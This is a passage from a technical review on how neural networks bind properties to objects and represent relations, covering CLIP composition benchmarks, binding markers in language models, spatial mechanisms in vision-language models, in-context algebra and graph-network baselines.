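These two studies tested different things. Koishigarina and colleagues found bindings in CLIP's vectors when they probed colours in captions that mentioned two objects. Garg and Shani also found that colour words survive well, but the largest losses were for relations in long captions. Their colour edits did not test binding, because the probe only had to name the new colour, not the object that had it. Neither study determined whether a linear probe can read each object's role from a short caption as easily as its colour.

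Both sets of probes also measure what can be read from a single vector, whereas CLIP's choices depend on the cosine between two vectors. That cosine reflected the colour information poorly until a matrix transformed it. To test relations, Garg and Shani had CLIP compare photographs with their original and edited captions. CLIP rated the correct caption higher in 62 per cent of colour edits but only 34 per cent of relation edits. The relation score is far enough below the 50 per cent expected by chance to suggest that CLIP favoured certain relation words whatever the picture showed.

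"Bag of words" describes CLIP's matching of two-object captions fairly well, at least for colours. It describes the vectors themselves poorly, because they contain more information about the colours of objects than a bag of words would, and less about some spatial relations.

### Changing the picture as well as the caption

ARO and SugarCrepe offer two captions for one image, so a model can still gain from preferring one caption regardless of the image. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) pairs every caption with its own image. An image generator made 1,776 small changes to 80 detailed scenes, altering 8 per cent of the pixels on average. A model passes only if both correct pairs of image and caption score higher than both incorrect ones. A model that scored the four pairs at random would pass one time in six (16.7 per cent), because 4 of the 24 possible orderings put both correct pairs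 on top.

All 22 models with separate image and text encoders scored below that level, and the best reached 13.9 per cent. They were especially poor at binding colours to objects. The models passed 17 to 52 per cent of the time when an edit changed the colour of one object, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8 per cent of the time when it swapped the colours of two objects. The exception, DreamLIP, had been trained with several detailed captions for each image and passed 18.6 per cent of the time.

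Because the four scores are related, a model can fall far below 16.7 per cent without systematically preferring the wrong colours. Delisle and Perona's inference of such a preference from results that low therefore does not follow. Suppose a model gives the following similarities.

| | Image: red tin, blue bottle | Image: blue tin, red bottle |
|---|---|---|
| "a red tin and a blue bottle" | 0.31 | 0.29 |
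| "a blue tin and a red bottle" | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The first caption scores higher for both images, so the model fails, but the interaction between caption and image is 0.31 − 0.29 − 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.01, which slightly favours the correct colours. If the score were just a caption score plus an image score, the interaction would be 0, and the model would fail every time without preferring either assignment of colours. Low pass rates therefore show that binding is too weak to outweigh a general preference for one caption or image. Checking how often the interaction is negative would show whether the models prefer the wrong colours.

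On this benchmark, NegCLIP scored 7.0 per cent across all types of edit, compared with 4.4 per cent for the version of CLIP it started from. Training on swapped captions as hard negatives seems to have helped a little, but much less than the ARO results suggested.

### Models that read image and caption together

CLIP, which dates from 2021, must compress the image and caption separately before comparing them. Delisle and Perona tested three models that instead process the two together, giving them 200 of the CompoSET cases and having them choose between two captions or two images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5 per cent, about three times as many as the best of the 22 encoders. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0 per cent.

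The two lower scores partly reflect the form of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct image 76.5 per cent of the time when it came first and 30.0 per cent when it came second. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. This removes the advantage of a lucky position, but what the model would have chosen without the bias remains unknown. The scores also combine all 16 types of edit, so it is unclear how much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's remaining difficulty comes from binding rather than from counting, small details or poses.

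Stronger models have appeared since, and multimodal models in late 2026 can score above 42.5 per cent. But other visual tasks remain very hard for recent models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the connected parts of a figure, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, while people averaged 96.1 per cent. Those problems do not test whether a model can tell which property belongs to which object, so a model could fail nearly all of them and still pass a swap test.

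## How networks represent relations when they do

A model can pass a swap test either by having learned the particular combinations in the test, such as a brown cube, or by applying a relation that also works for elements it has never seen together. Removal tests do not distinguish the two, because both produce interactions.

Suppose three models learn to detect repeats, outputting 1 when two letters are the same and 0 when they differ. The training data include every pair of A and B (AA, AB, BA and BB). C and D occur only by themselves, so the models have useful embeddings for them but have never had to compare them.

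| Input | Additive model | Learned combinations | General relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA or BB, in training | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| AB or BA, in training | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| CC or DD, new | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| CD or DC, new | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| f(A, A) + f(B, B) − f(A, B) − f(B, A) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The same sum for C and D | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The interaction between A and B rules out the additive model but is identical in the other two models, so only performance on the new pairs distinguishes those two. The matrix that repaired CLIP's matching of coloured objects behaved much like the model of learned combinations, since it almost always failed on new pairs of colour and object.

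For such a test to be fair, the model must have seen each element in training, since a failure might otherwise only reflect an untrained embedding. The new pairs also shouldn't resemble the old ones too closely. A model that has learned "navy square" might get "blue square" right because the two are similar, without a general way to link colours to shapes.

### Two scenes with the same sum

Many interpretability researchers assume that a network's internal vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where each vᵢ stands for something like "red" or "duck" and aᵢ is its strength. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) ask whether such vectors have any structure beyond this "bag of features". If they do not, a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck get the same vector. This question is about a single internal vector,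 not about whether the whole network is additive over its input. A network could use many interactions between its inputs to compute one direction that means "duck on top", and the vector could still be a weighted sum that includes that direction.

In the table, four coordinates stand for red, blue, square and circle, so red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and square is (0, 0, 1, 0). The first row adds up the features of each scene, which loses the pairing of colours with shapes. The other rows show two codes that preserve it.

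| Code | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Second object doubled | (1, 2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1, 2) |
| One coordinate per combination | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The second row is a very simple case of matrix binding. If x and y are the vectors of the two objects, matrix binding represents the scene as

r = Ax + By,

with a different matrix for each object. Here A leaves the square's vector alone and B doubles the circle's, so a colour and a shape with the same number belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas consider large random matrices instead, which turn the two objects' features into nearly perpendicular directions that a later layer can read separately. The reading gets less accurate as the number of objects grows. The code is still a sum over pairs of object and slot, like the sums over word-position pairs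 that told the horse and the grass apart. Some other part of the network has to work out that red and square go into the same slot.

The last row of the table comes from multiplying features. If red is (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1), the outer product of a colour and a shape is a two-by-two grid with a 1 in the cell for that combination. Adding the two objects' grids and reading off the cells gives the row. Multiplying the summed grid by the vector for "square" returns the colour of the square. This works for any colour and shape, including pairs that never occurred in training. But a network might instead have memorised one direction for each combination in its training data, and the vectors for those combinations would look the same.

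Outer products are also large. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers give a grid of a million, so most proposals compress the grid and accept some error. A transformer can represent a relation without an outer product because it keeps a separate vector for every word or patch. One word's vector can contain a pointer to another word's position, or both vectors can contain the same identifier.

Wattenberg and Viégas offer these codes mostly as hypotheses, and the evidence they cite for product codes is mixed. The choice of code would matter for interpretability tools that search a network for feature directions. With matrix binding, such a tool would find "red" twice, once for each slot, and removing only one of the two directions might change less than expected. With product codes, m features could turn into m² directions, and the search might miss combinations as rare as "inspiring architecture".

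Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much of the pairing a vector contains. They define the binding information in a representation Z as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where O records which of all possible objects are present, H(O) is the uncertainty about O beforehand, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. The plain sum leaves all of that uncertainty in place, so it contains 0 bits of binding information. Each of the other codes contains 1 bit.

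Researchers estimated the amount of binding information in vision transformers by training probes to name the objects in a scene. The vector that summarises the whole image contained less than half of this information, while the patch vectors together contained nearly all of it. A weak probe can only underestimate the amount, so the summary vector may contain somewhat more than they found.

Most of the binding information they found in the summary vector was quadratic, meaning that a probe had to multiply coordinates to read it. Reading bindings from the doubled code also requires multiplication if either object may come first. The red square and blue circle are then coded as (1, 2, 1, 2) or (2, 1, 2, 1), and the other scene as (2, 1, 1, 2) or (1, 2, 2, 1). Both scenes average 1.5 in every coordinate, so no linear probe can separate them. The squared difference between the "red" and "square"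 coordinates separates them, because it is 0 for the first scene and 1 for the second. A linear probe's failure to find a binding is therefore weak evidence that the binding is absent.

### Order markers in language models

Language models appear to bind words with identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA-30B texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They propose that the model adds a marker vector to each name and each country:

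vector of a country = content of the country + marker of its pair,

and likewise for names. Alice and France get the first marker, Bob and Thailand the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose marker matches Bob's. The markers do not depend on the content, so they would work equally well for a name and a country that had never occurred together.

The evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some internal vectors from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors for Alice's country with those for the first country in another text, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. They also changed the position signals so that the two names, or the two countries, appeared to have traded places in the text. The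 answers hardly changed, so the marker is not simply the word's position.

They then swapped only the markers. They averaged the vectors of the first and second countries over 500 texts, which cancels out the particular countries, so subtracting the first average from the second leaves the difference between their markers. Adding this difference to France's vector and subtracting it from Thailand's should bind France to Bob and Thailand to Alice. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original text.

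| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| countries' markers swapped | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| names' markers swapped | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| both swapped | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| countries shifted in a random direction | 0.98 | 1.00 |

After the swap, accuracy fell to almost 0 because the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the swap had only damaged the vectors, the model would have been guessing between two countries and accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. Swapping both sets of markers matched them up again and restored the right answers.

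The markers also transfer between tasks. For texts about three people, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones from texts about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, against 0.88 with markers from the original task. The scheme is common but not universal. Accuracy was only 0.47 with markers from short biographies, and one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

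Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the markers encode order. They gave Llama 2 lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as one beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and looked for the directions along which the boxes' internal vectors varied most. In the middle layers, one direction ordered the boxes by their place in the list. When the researchers moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and two steps gave the map. Further steps gave later items, though the model sometimes repeated or skipped one, because the places occupy neighbouring ranges on a continuous scale.

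### Longer lists

A continuous scale gets crowded when the list is long. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty groups and found that order markers become unreliable in the middle. They designed pairs of texts in which three possible mechanisms lead to different answers. One text runs "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last word of the second question into the first run, just before the model retrieves its answer. What the model then says depends on what that vector contains:

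- If it contains a place in the list, the answer is "jam", because Ann came second in the other text and jam is second here.
- If it contains the name Ann, the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in the first text.
- If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer is "pie".

The model needs the pointer to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the vector for "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The model has to find "tea" first and use it to get a pointer back to "Tim".

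With twenty groups in the list, position determined almost all of Gemma 2 2B's answers for groups at the beginning and end, but only about 20 per cent for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers for middle groups were items close to the correct position, as one would expect if the model marked position imprecisely. The name and the pointer gave more precise signals for these groups. The same mixture of position, name and pointer appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

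Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula that adds the three signals to predict the model's answers. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an item's exact place in the list scored 0.44, worse than assuming that all items are equally likely. This score understates how useful order is, because order alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84 when they spread the probability over neighbouring places, depending on which word in the group the question asked for.

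All three mechanisms can bind words that have never occurred together. A language model that makes mistakes in a long list may therefore still be using relations, but applying the right relation to a neighbouring item.

### Layout across the whole image

Models that answer questions about images also use order, but much of it comes from a different source. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five such models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. Like LLaVA, each model passes image tokens from a vision encoder to a language model. The simplest images showed three coloured squares in a row or column, and the models had to name the colour of the square next to a given square.

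The researchers first copied the vector at the last word of the question from one run to another, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this had no effect up to layer 19. Copying at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour in the current image at the position asked about in the other run. From layer 23, it made the model name the colour from the other image. The model apparently identified which square the question referred to before retrieving the colour.

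To find out where the position information came from, they trained linear probes on the vision encoder's output tokens for the squares. The probes learned to tell left, middle and right apart almost perfectly. When applied to the empty background, the probes labelled it in vertical strips, so even the token for a blank patch above the left square was labelled "left".

Patching showed that the language model uses these strips. Cui and colleagues replaced tokens on the left of an image with tokens from the right of another, and vice versa, choosing images so that the colours stayed the same. Replacing only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the model's answer, but replacing the whole strips made it name the square on the opposite side. This may help explain why shuffling LLaVA's image tokens did so little harm, although LLaVA was not one of the five models.

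The language model can also produce order information by itself. Cui and colleagues removed the layout from the tokens by replacing each square's tokens with those from an image where it stood alone in the centre, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. Patching only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer. The language model had built a weaker, more local version of the layout, presumably from the order of the tokens.

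The last experiment used 2,687 photographs from COCO and questions about whether one object was, for example, to the left of another. The researchers added the probes' directions to every image token, so they didn't need to know where the objects were.

| | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy | Errors corrected | Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 53% | – | 60% | – |
| random directions added | 57% | 10% | 65% | 13% |
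| layout directions added | 72% | 40% | 82% | 55% |

These figures are somewhat inflated. The strength of the change varied from image to image, and the accuracy gains include the corrected errors without subtracting the right answers that the change made wrong. The comparison with random directions is fairer, and the layout directions still corrected about four times as many errors. The change also still corrected errors when the researchers chose its strength on one set of images and tested it on another.

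How the correction works is less clear. Adding the same vector to every token does not increase the difference between a left token and a right one, so it must help indirectly, through the nonlinear steps that follow. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements also corrected 33 per cent of vertical errors, compared with 35 per cent for directions learned from vertical ones. Cui and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared code for order. Another possibility is that the correction makes the language model rely more on spatial information of any kind.

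### A small network that learns left and right

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) studied how a network comes to represent a spatial relation, which the results above don't show. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, they trained a very small version of CLIP on images made of a single row of ten pixels. Each object is one pixel with a number from 1 to 20, and a caption might be "17 is on the left of 19".

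Their main test checks whether the network has learned a general relation or only particular combinations of objects. During training, objects 1 to 15 appeared in pairs, while objects 16 to 20 appeared only alone. The network then had to find the right captions for pairs of the last five. It succeeded if training had included enough different objects, but showing each pair in more positions made little difference. In a version with two-dimensional images of four by four pixels, it chose the right caption for 98 per cent of the new pairs.

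To see how this worked, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced each encoder to a single attention layer, which still generalised. In the vision encoder, a summary token attends to the objects. One attention head gave more weight to whichever object was on the right, whether that was 17 or 19, and other heads favoured the left. Each token's vector is the sum of an object part E and a position part P, so the main term of the attention score splits into four:

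(E + P)W(E + P)ᵀ = EWEᵀ + EWPᵀ + PWEᵀ + PWPᵀ,

where W combines the query and key matrices. The second term, EWPᵀ, forms a slope across the image. In the head that favours the right, it raises the score of every pixel a little more than that of its left-hand neighbour. Networks that failed on new pairs had no such slope.

The softmax turns this slope into a comparison. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 per pixel and only the two objects compete for attention. An object at pixel 5 then gets 12 per cent of the weight if the other is at pixel 9, and 88 per cent if the other is at pixel 1. Its position is the same in both cases, but its contribution depends on whether it is the object on the right. The network therefore represents the relation through the same competition for attention that makes transformers non-additive.

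When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the EWPᵀ term from the trained network, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 0.5. The network still found captions with the right pair but did not distinguish which object was on the left. Removing position from the value vectors had the same effect, so the network depended on position in both places.

The task was harder for the network when captions could also use "on the right of", since each image then had two correct descriptions. The network generalised with two layers in its text encoder but not with one. CLIP's failure to reliably tell left from right is therefore not an unavoidable result of encoding images and captions separately. However, these images are extremely simple, and nobody has shown that full-sized models trained on photographs use the same slope.

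### A few attention heads for direction

In larger models, a few attention heads seem to be indispensable for questions about direction. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski examined versions of Gemma 3, Ministral 3 and InternVL3.5 with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They asked each model the same question about two images that showed the same two objects with their positions swapped, so the right answer reversed. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the model's run on one image to its run on the other and measured how much the answer changed.

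A few heads in the language model had a clear effect. In Ministral, six of the ten most influential heads for left/right were also in the top ten for both above/below and front/behind. Replacing the outputs of its top seven heads, out of 832, with their averages removed more than 90 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer. The same reduction typically took one head out of 272 in Gemma, and twelve out of 1,152 in InternVL.

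These heads cannot do the task alone. When Stöhr and colleagues kept only the top-ranked heads and replaced the rest with averages, they had to keep at least 71 per cent of the heads to preserve half of the preference. The computation may be spread across many heads, with the few indispensable ones passing on its result.

Patching any single head in the vision encoder had no measurable effect, yet Cui and colleagues found that the encoder is the main source of layout when they replaced whole strips of tokens after it had finished. Both results can hold if many heads write the same layout into many tokens, because changing one head then does little. Patching heads one at a time is therefore a poor way to find information that a network stores redundantly.

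Stöhr and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing the output h of the important heads:

h → h + α⟨h − μ, v⟩v,

where μ is the head's average output, v is the direction that separates opposite answers, and α is 2.75. If a head leans towards "left" by 0.2 along this direction, the change increases the lean to 0.75. If it leans towards "right" by 0.2, the lean to the right grows by the same factor. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this amplifies whatever the head already signals about the particular image.

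| | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 4B | 96.5% | 1.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 85.0% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.4% | 7.9 |

Changing the same number of randomly chosen heads did not produce these gains. The formula cannot supply a signal that the head lacks, so in some of the original errors the head's signal must already have favoured the right answer, but too weakly to decide the output. The gains varied widely across image sets. Ministral improved by 21 points on one set and lost 2 on another, and most of InternVL's average gain came from a single set.

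### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

In all these tasks the elements had familiar meanings, so a network could have drawn on what it had learned about particular words or objects. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *In-Context Algebra*, where they trained small transformers on equations from groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. The rule must satisfy certain laws, including that one element, the identity, leaves every other element unchanged when combined with it.

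The network receives a series of equations such as "dc = c" and has to complete the last one. The letters stand for different elements in each series, so d might be the identity in one and three o'clock in the next. The right answer for "dp" therefore changes between series, and the network can't find it by memorising answers or giving each letter a fixed contribution. It can only use how the letters relate to one another in the given equations.

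The main network had four layers, and its accuracy rose with the number of equations in the series. To find out which rules it had learned, Todd and colleagues built sets of test series that each contained the equations needed for one rule.

| Rule | Equations given | Query | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier equation | dp = p | dp | p | 100% |
| Copy it with the letters reversed | km = t | mk | t | 99% |
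| Use the identity | dc = c | dp | p | 100% |
| Rule out other answers | kk = m, kt = k | km | t | 97% |
| Chain equations together | gh = y, xg = f, fh = z | xy | z | 60% |

The fourth rule works because combining k with different elements must give different results. If the group consists of k, m and t, and the answers m and k are already taken, only t is left. In the last row, y is gh, so xy = x(gh) = (xg)h = fh = z.

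In ordinary series, the network could often just copy the answer. When Todd and colleagues excluded both forms of copying, the last three rules could together solve an average of 84.7 per cent of the queries across series of different lengths, and the network solved 87.3 per cent. The rules therefore account for most of its performance, though it must have solved a few queries some other way. It was also almost perfect on groups of eight elements that had not occurred in training. Its accuracy fell sharply on arbitrary tables of combinations that obey none of the usual laws, as it should, because the given equations provide no way to work out a new one.

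One attention head did nearly all the copying. It attended to the answer of an earlier matching equation and raised the logit of that letter. When the researchers inserted a false equation, the head promoted the false answer. It also copied answers from reversed equations in groups where km and mk differ, so the network had learned a rule that was useful but not always correct.

The identity rule combines two operations. For the query "dp", one head raises the logits of both d and p. Another head attends to earlier equations that show d is the identity and lowers the logit of d, so p has the highest logit. Ruling out answers works similarly. Part of the final attention layer's output raises the logits of all letters in the same group, and another part lowers the logits of those that the earlier equations exclude. When Todd and colleagues swapped each part separately between two runs, the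 network nearly always gave the answer that the new combination implied. This last step only adds up contributions to each letter's logit, and the relations determine which letters receive them.

The skills appeared in the same order each time the researchers repeated the training. The network learned early which letters belong together, then rather suddenly began to copy. Its ability to apply the identity rule and its ability to rule out answers then improved together, and it learned to chain equations last.

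## Why training can settle on a sum

The algebra networks had to learn relations, because no letter had a fixed meaning that a sum could use. Most training data don't require this. A network may come to act like an additive model because a sum is enough to do well on its task. Or it may learn the separate contributions of the elements early and their interactions much later, so that it is still mostly adding if training stops too soon. In the first case the data have to change, while in the second longer training should help.

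### Deleting every edge of a graph

Graphs make it easy to test whether a task needs relations. A graph consists of nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and edges that connect them, such as chemical bonds. A typical graph network repeatedly updates each node's vector:

new vector = σ(W₁ × own vector + W₂ × sum of the neighbours' vectors),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a nonlinearity. To classify a whole graph, it then pools the node vectors. Deleting the edges removes the term with W₂ and leaves the elements untouched. Each node then goes through the network alone until the pooling step, as in Deep Sets.

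In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) compared five graph networks with baselines that ignore graph structure, using more than 47,000 training runs. The models classify proteins as enzymes or non-enzymes in the D&D and PROTEINS datasets, enzymes into six classes in ENZYMES, and small molecules into two classes in NCI1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

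| Dataset | Baseline without edges | Best of five graph networks |
|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| ENZYMES | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| NCI1 | 69.8 | 80.0 |

On PROTEINS, the baseline received only the counts of each protein's three types of node, and no graph network did better. Errica and colleagues point out that either the task doesn't need the edges or the graph networks failed to use them. They lean towards the second explanation, since chemists know that structure affects the properties of molecules. The result also doesn't show that an additive model would be enough, because the baseline passes the sum through a small network that can make the counts interact.

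Classifying NCI1 molecules clearly requires the edges. Errica and colleagues add that even a baseline with 10,000 hidden units reached only about 67 per cent on its training molecules, while the graph network GIN memorised nearly all of them. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuned baseline scored 69.8 per cent on new molecules. The large baseline had evidently not learned all it could from the atom counts.

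*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) includes two artificial tasks designed so that the edges matter. In PATTERN, a network has to find the nodes in a particular kind of subgraph, and in CLUSTER it has to sort nodes into communities. A model without edges scored 50.5 per cent on PATTERN and 21.0 on CLUSTER, while the best graph network scored 86.5 and 76.1. But GraphSage, a graph network that received every edge, also scored only 50.5 on PATTERN. A graph network can therefore score no better than a model without edges on a task that other graph networks solve by using them.

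A sum can also benefit from relations that were computed in advance and included in the features. The nodes in IMDB-BINARY, a collection of networks of film actors, have no features of their own. When Errica and colleagues gave each node its degree, which is its number of neighbours, the baseline's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 70.8 per cent, against 71.2 for the best graph network. Dwivedi and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes recorded the position and brightness of small regions. Their model without edges scored 95.3 per cent, above the 90.7 of GCN, a standard graph network, and two points below the best model.

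In *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?*, Faber, Lu and Wattenhofer (2021) trained each model 100 times and counted an individual prediction as solved if it was right more often than guessing could explain. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, a model given only node features solved 58.6 per cent of predictions, one given only edges solved 34.6 per cent, and at least one of the two solved 74.0 per cent. The best graph network solved 82.8 per cent, so it gained something from combining features and edges. On PROTEINS, the best graph network solved 61.6 per cent, fewer than the 64.3 per cent solved by at least one of the two simpler models.

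### Graph benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

All of these comparisons are at least five years old, but researchers still use many of the same datasets. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues re-examined 13 of them (*No Metric to Rule Them All*, 2025). In some versions of each dataset, they deleted all the edges, connected every pair of nodes, or rewired the edges at random. In others, they replaced the node features. They then tuned three standard graph networks separately on each version.

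On NCI1, the networks did best on the original data, as they should if both edges and features matter. On ENZYMES, they were significantly more accurate with no edges at all, and on D&D they did best with random edges. On PROTEINS, one of the two performance measures showed no significant difference between the original data and any altered version, even the one with random features. The networks must have used something there that every change preserved, possibly the number of nodes. Coupette and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using NCI1 to compare graph methods but stop using ENZYMES and PROTEINS.

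Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected 27,723 results from 885 papers and asked how often graph methods beat a plain network that classifies each node from its own features. In 57.3 per cent of papers that used Cornell, a dataset in which linked nodes usually have different labels, the best plain-network result from the whole literature beat every other method the paper reported. This comparison favours the plain network, because the other methods' results come from a single paper. Use of the older collection that includes ENZYMES has declined, but Cornell and similar datasets appeared in 42.4 per cent of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five common groups of benchmarks. A graph network's score on such data is weak evidence of whether it can use relations.

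### When graph networks should ignore the edges

Training does not always find the simplest rule that fits, and a graph network can learn to use edges that carry no information. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which the label depends only on the sum of the node features, and each pair of nodes is connected at random with probability 1/2. The network could have ignored the edges by setting W₂ to zero, but it did not. It scored 97.5 per cent when trained without the edges and 94.5 per cent when trained with them.

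Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards solutions with small weights. In a linear network with one layer, a node with d neighbours has a total weight of w₁ + d × w₂ in the sum. Suppose every node in the training data has five neighbours and the total should be 1. Ignoring the edges requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the squares of these weights add up to 1. But w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26 give the same total, and their squares add up to only 1/26. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training converges to this second kind of solution.

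The two solutions agree when all nodes have the same number of neighbours. In a star-shaped graph of 20 nodes, however, the centre has 19 neighbours and every other node has one. The centre then gets a weight of 96/26 and each of the others 6/26, a sixteenfold difference. In the experiments, a network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node was always right on other graphs whose nodes all had the same number of neighbours, but only 75.9 per cent of the time on stars. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited training data from one kind of graph, a linear graph network can be wrong at least a quarter of the time on another kind, although the same sum determines the labels in both.

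They also tried to even out the number of neighbours per node in real graphs by adding specially marked edges between nodes with few neighbours. On PROTEINS, a model without edges reached 74.1 per cent accuracy. Four graph networks scored just below that before the change and between 74.8 and 76.7 per cent after it. This supports the view that the edges in PROTEINS contain useful information that ordinary graph networks miss. But most of these margins are no larger than the variation between runs, and none of the four networks overtook the model without edges on ENZYMES or D&D.

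### Average pooling in a shopping recommender

A sum can also be nearly sufficient in a commercial application. *CASE* (Cao, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Walmart that predicts which of a shopper's earlier purchases will be in the next basket. The system first summarises when the shopper bought each item, to pick up habits such as buying milk every week. A set encoder then uses the Set Transformer's attention with inducing points to let the items influence one another. Cao and colleagues tried removing this encoder or replacing its attention with average pooling, which gives every item the same summary of the set. The table shows how often the recommendations were right on Instacart, a public collection of grocery orders.

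| How items influence one another | Top recommendation | Top ten recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| average pooling | 54.1% | 31.5% |
| set attention | 54.8% | 31.6% |

Average pooling provided about three quarters of the benefit of set attention in both columns. Attention made the top recommendation right for about 24 more of the 3,744 shoppers in the test data. Cao and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. Removing the purchase times reduced the accuracy of the top recommendation far more, to 33.3 per cent. The most important information here is when the shopper last bought the item, and a model can learn that one item at a time. The version with average pooling is still not additive, because later layers can combine each item with the summary of the others.

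### Means before pairs

Apart from what the data require, researchers have also studied the order in which a network learns. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, found that classifiers first learn how the classes differ in their averages. A network can use these differences by adding up evidence from each input number separately. Biderman, Khan and colleagues recount in *Position* (2026) that the classifiers next learn covariances, which describe how two input numbers vary together, and only later learn patterns that involve more than two.

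In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested networks on artificial data that reproduced only the simpler statistics of real data. The networks' error on these data first fell, then rose because they had begun to rely on patterns that the artificial data lacked. Belrose and colleagues also found that the Pythia language models learned how often each token occurs before learning which tokens follow one another.

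### Copying a text without its higher interactions

To go beyond neighbouring pairs, one needs texts that contain interactions up to a chosen order and no higher. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made such texts with a restricted kind of transformer. It guesses a hidden word from the words around it, as BERT does, but its attention weights depend only on position. With one layer, the logits for the hidden word are

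Σ Aⱼ V(xⱼ), summed over the other words xⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the weight of position j and V(xⱼ) is a fixed vector for each word. This is an additive model of the context. Rende and colleagues call it a "two-body" model because they count the hidden word as well, so each term involves that word and one other.

Further layers follow a squaring step. Since (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², squaring a sum multiplies its terms in pairs. A model with two layers can therefore represent interactions among three words, the hidden one and two from the context. In general, n layers allow interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words. The main experiment had three steps:

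1. The researchers trained restricted models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.
2. They took 620 passages from the test stories and repeatedly replaced single words with suggestions from one of the restricted models, accepting or rejecting each change according to how probable the model rated the result. Twenty passes through the text gave a copy, or clone, with roughly the interactions that this model could represent.
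3. They trained an ordinary transformer with four layers on the original stories and measured its error on each clone as training went on.

The clones are not good English. One made with two layers includes the words "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The clones are useful because only patterns simple enough to survive the copying can produce an improvement on the simplest clone.

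| Clone | Largest interactions | Error of the ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| two layers | 3 words | little change after about 10,000 steps |
| four layers | 9 words | little change after about 30,000 steps |
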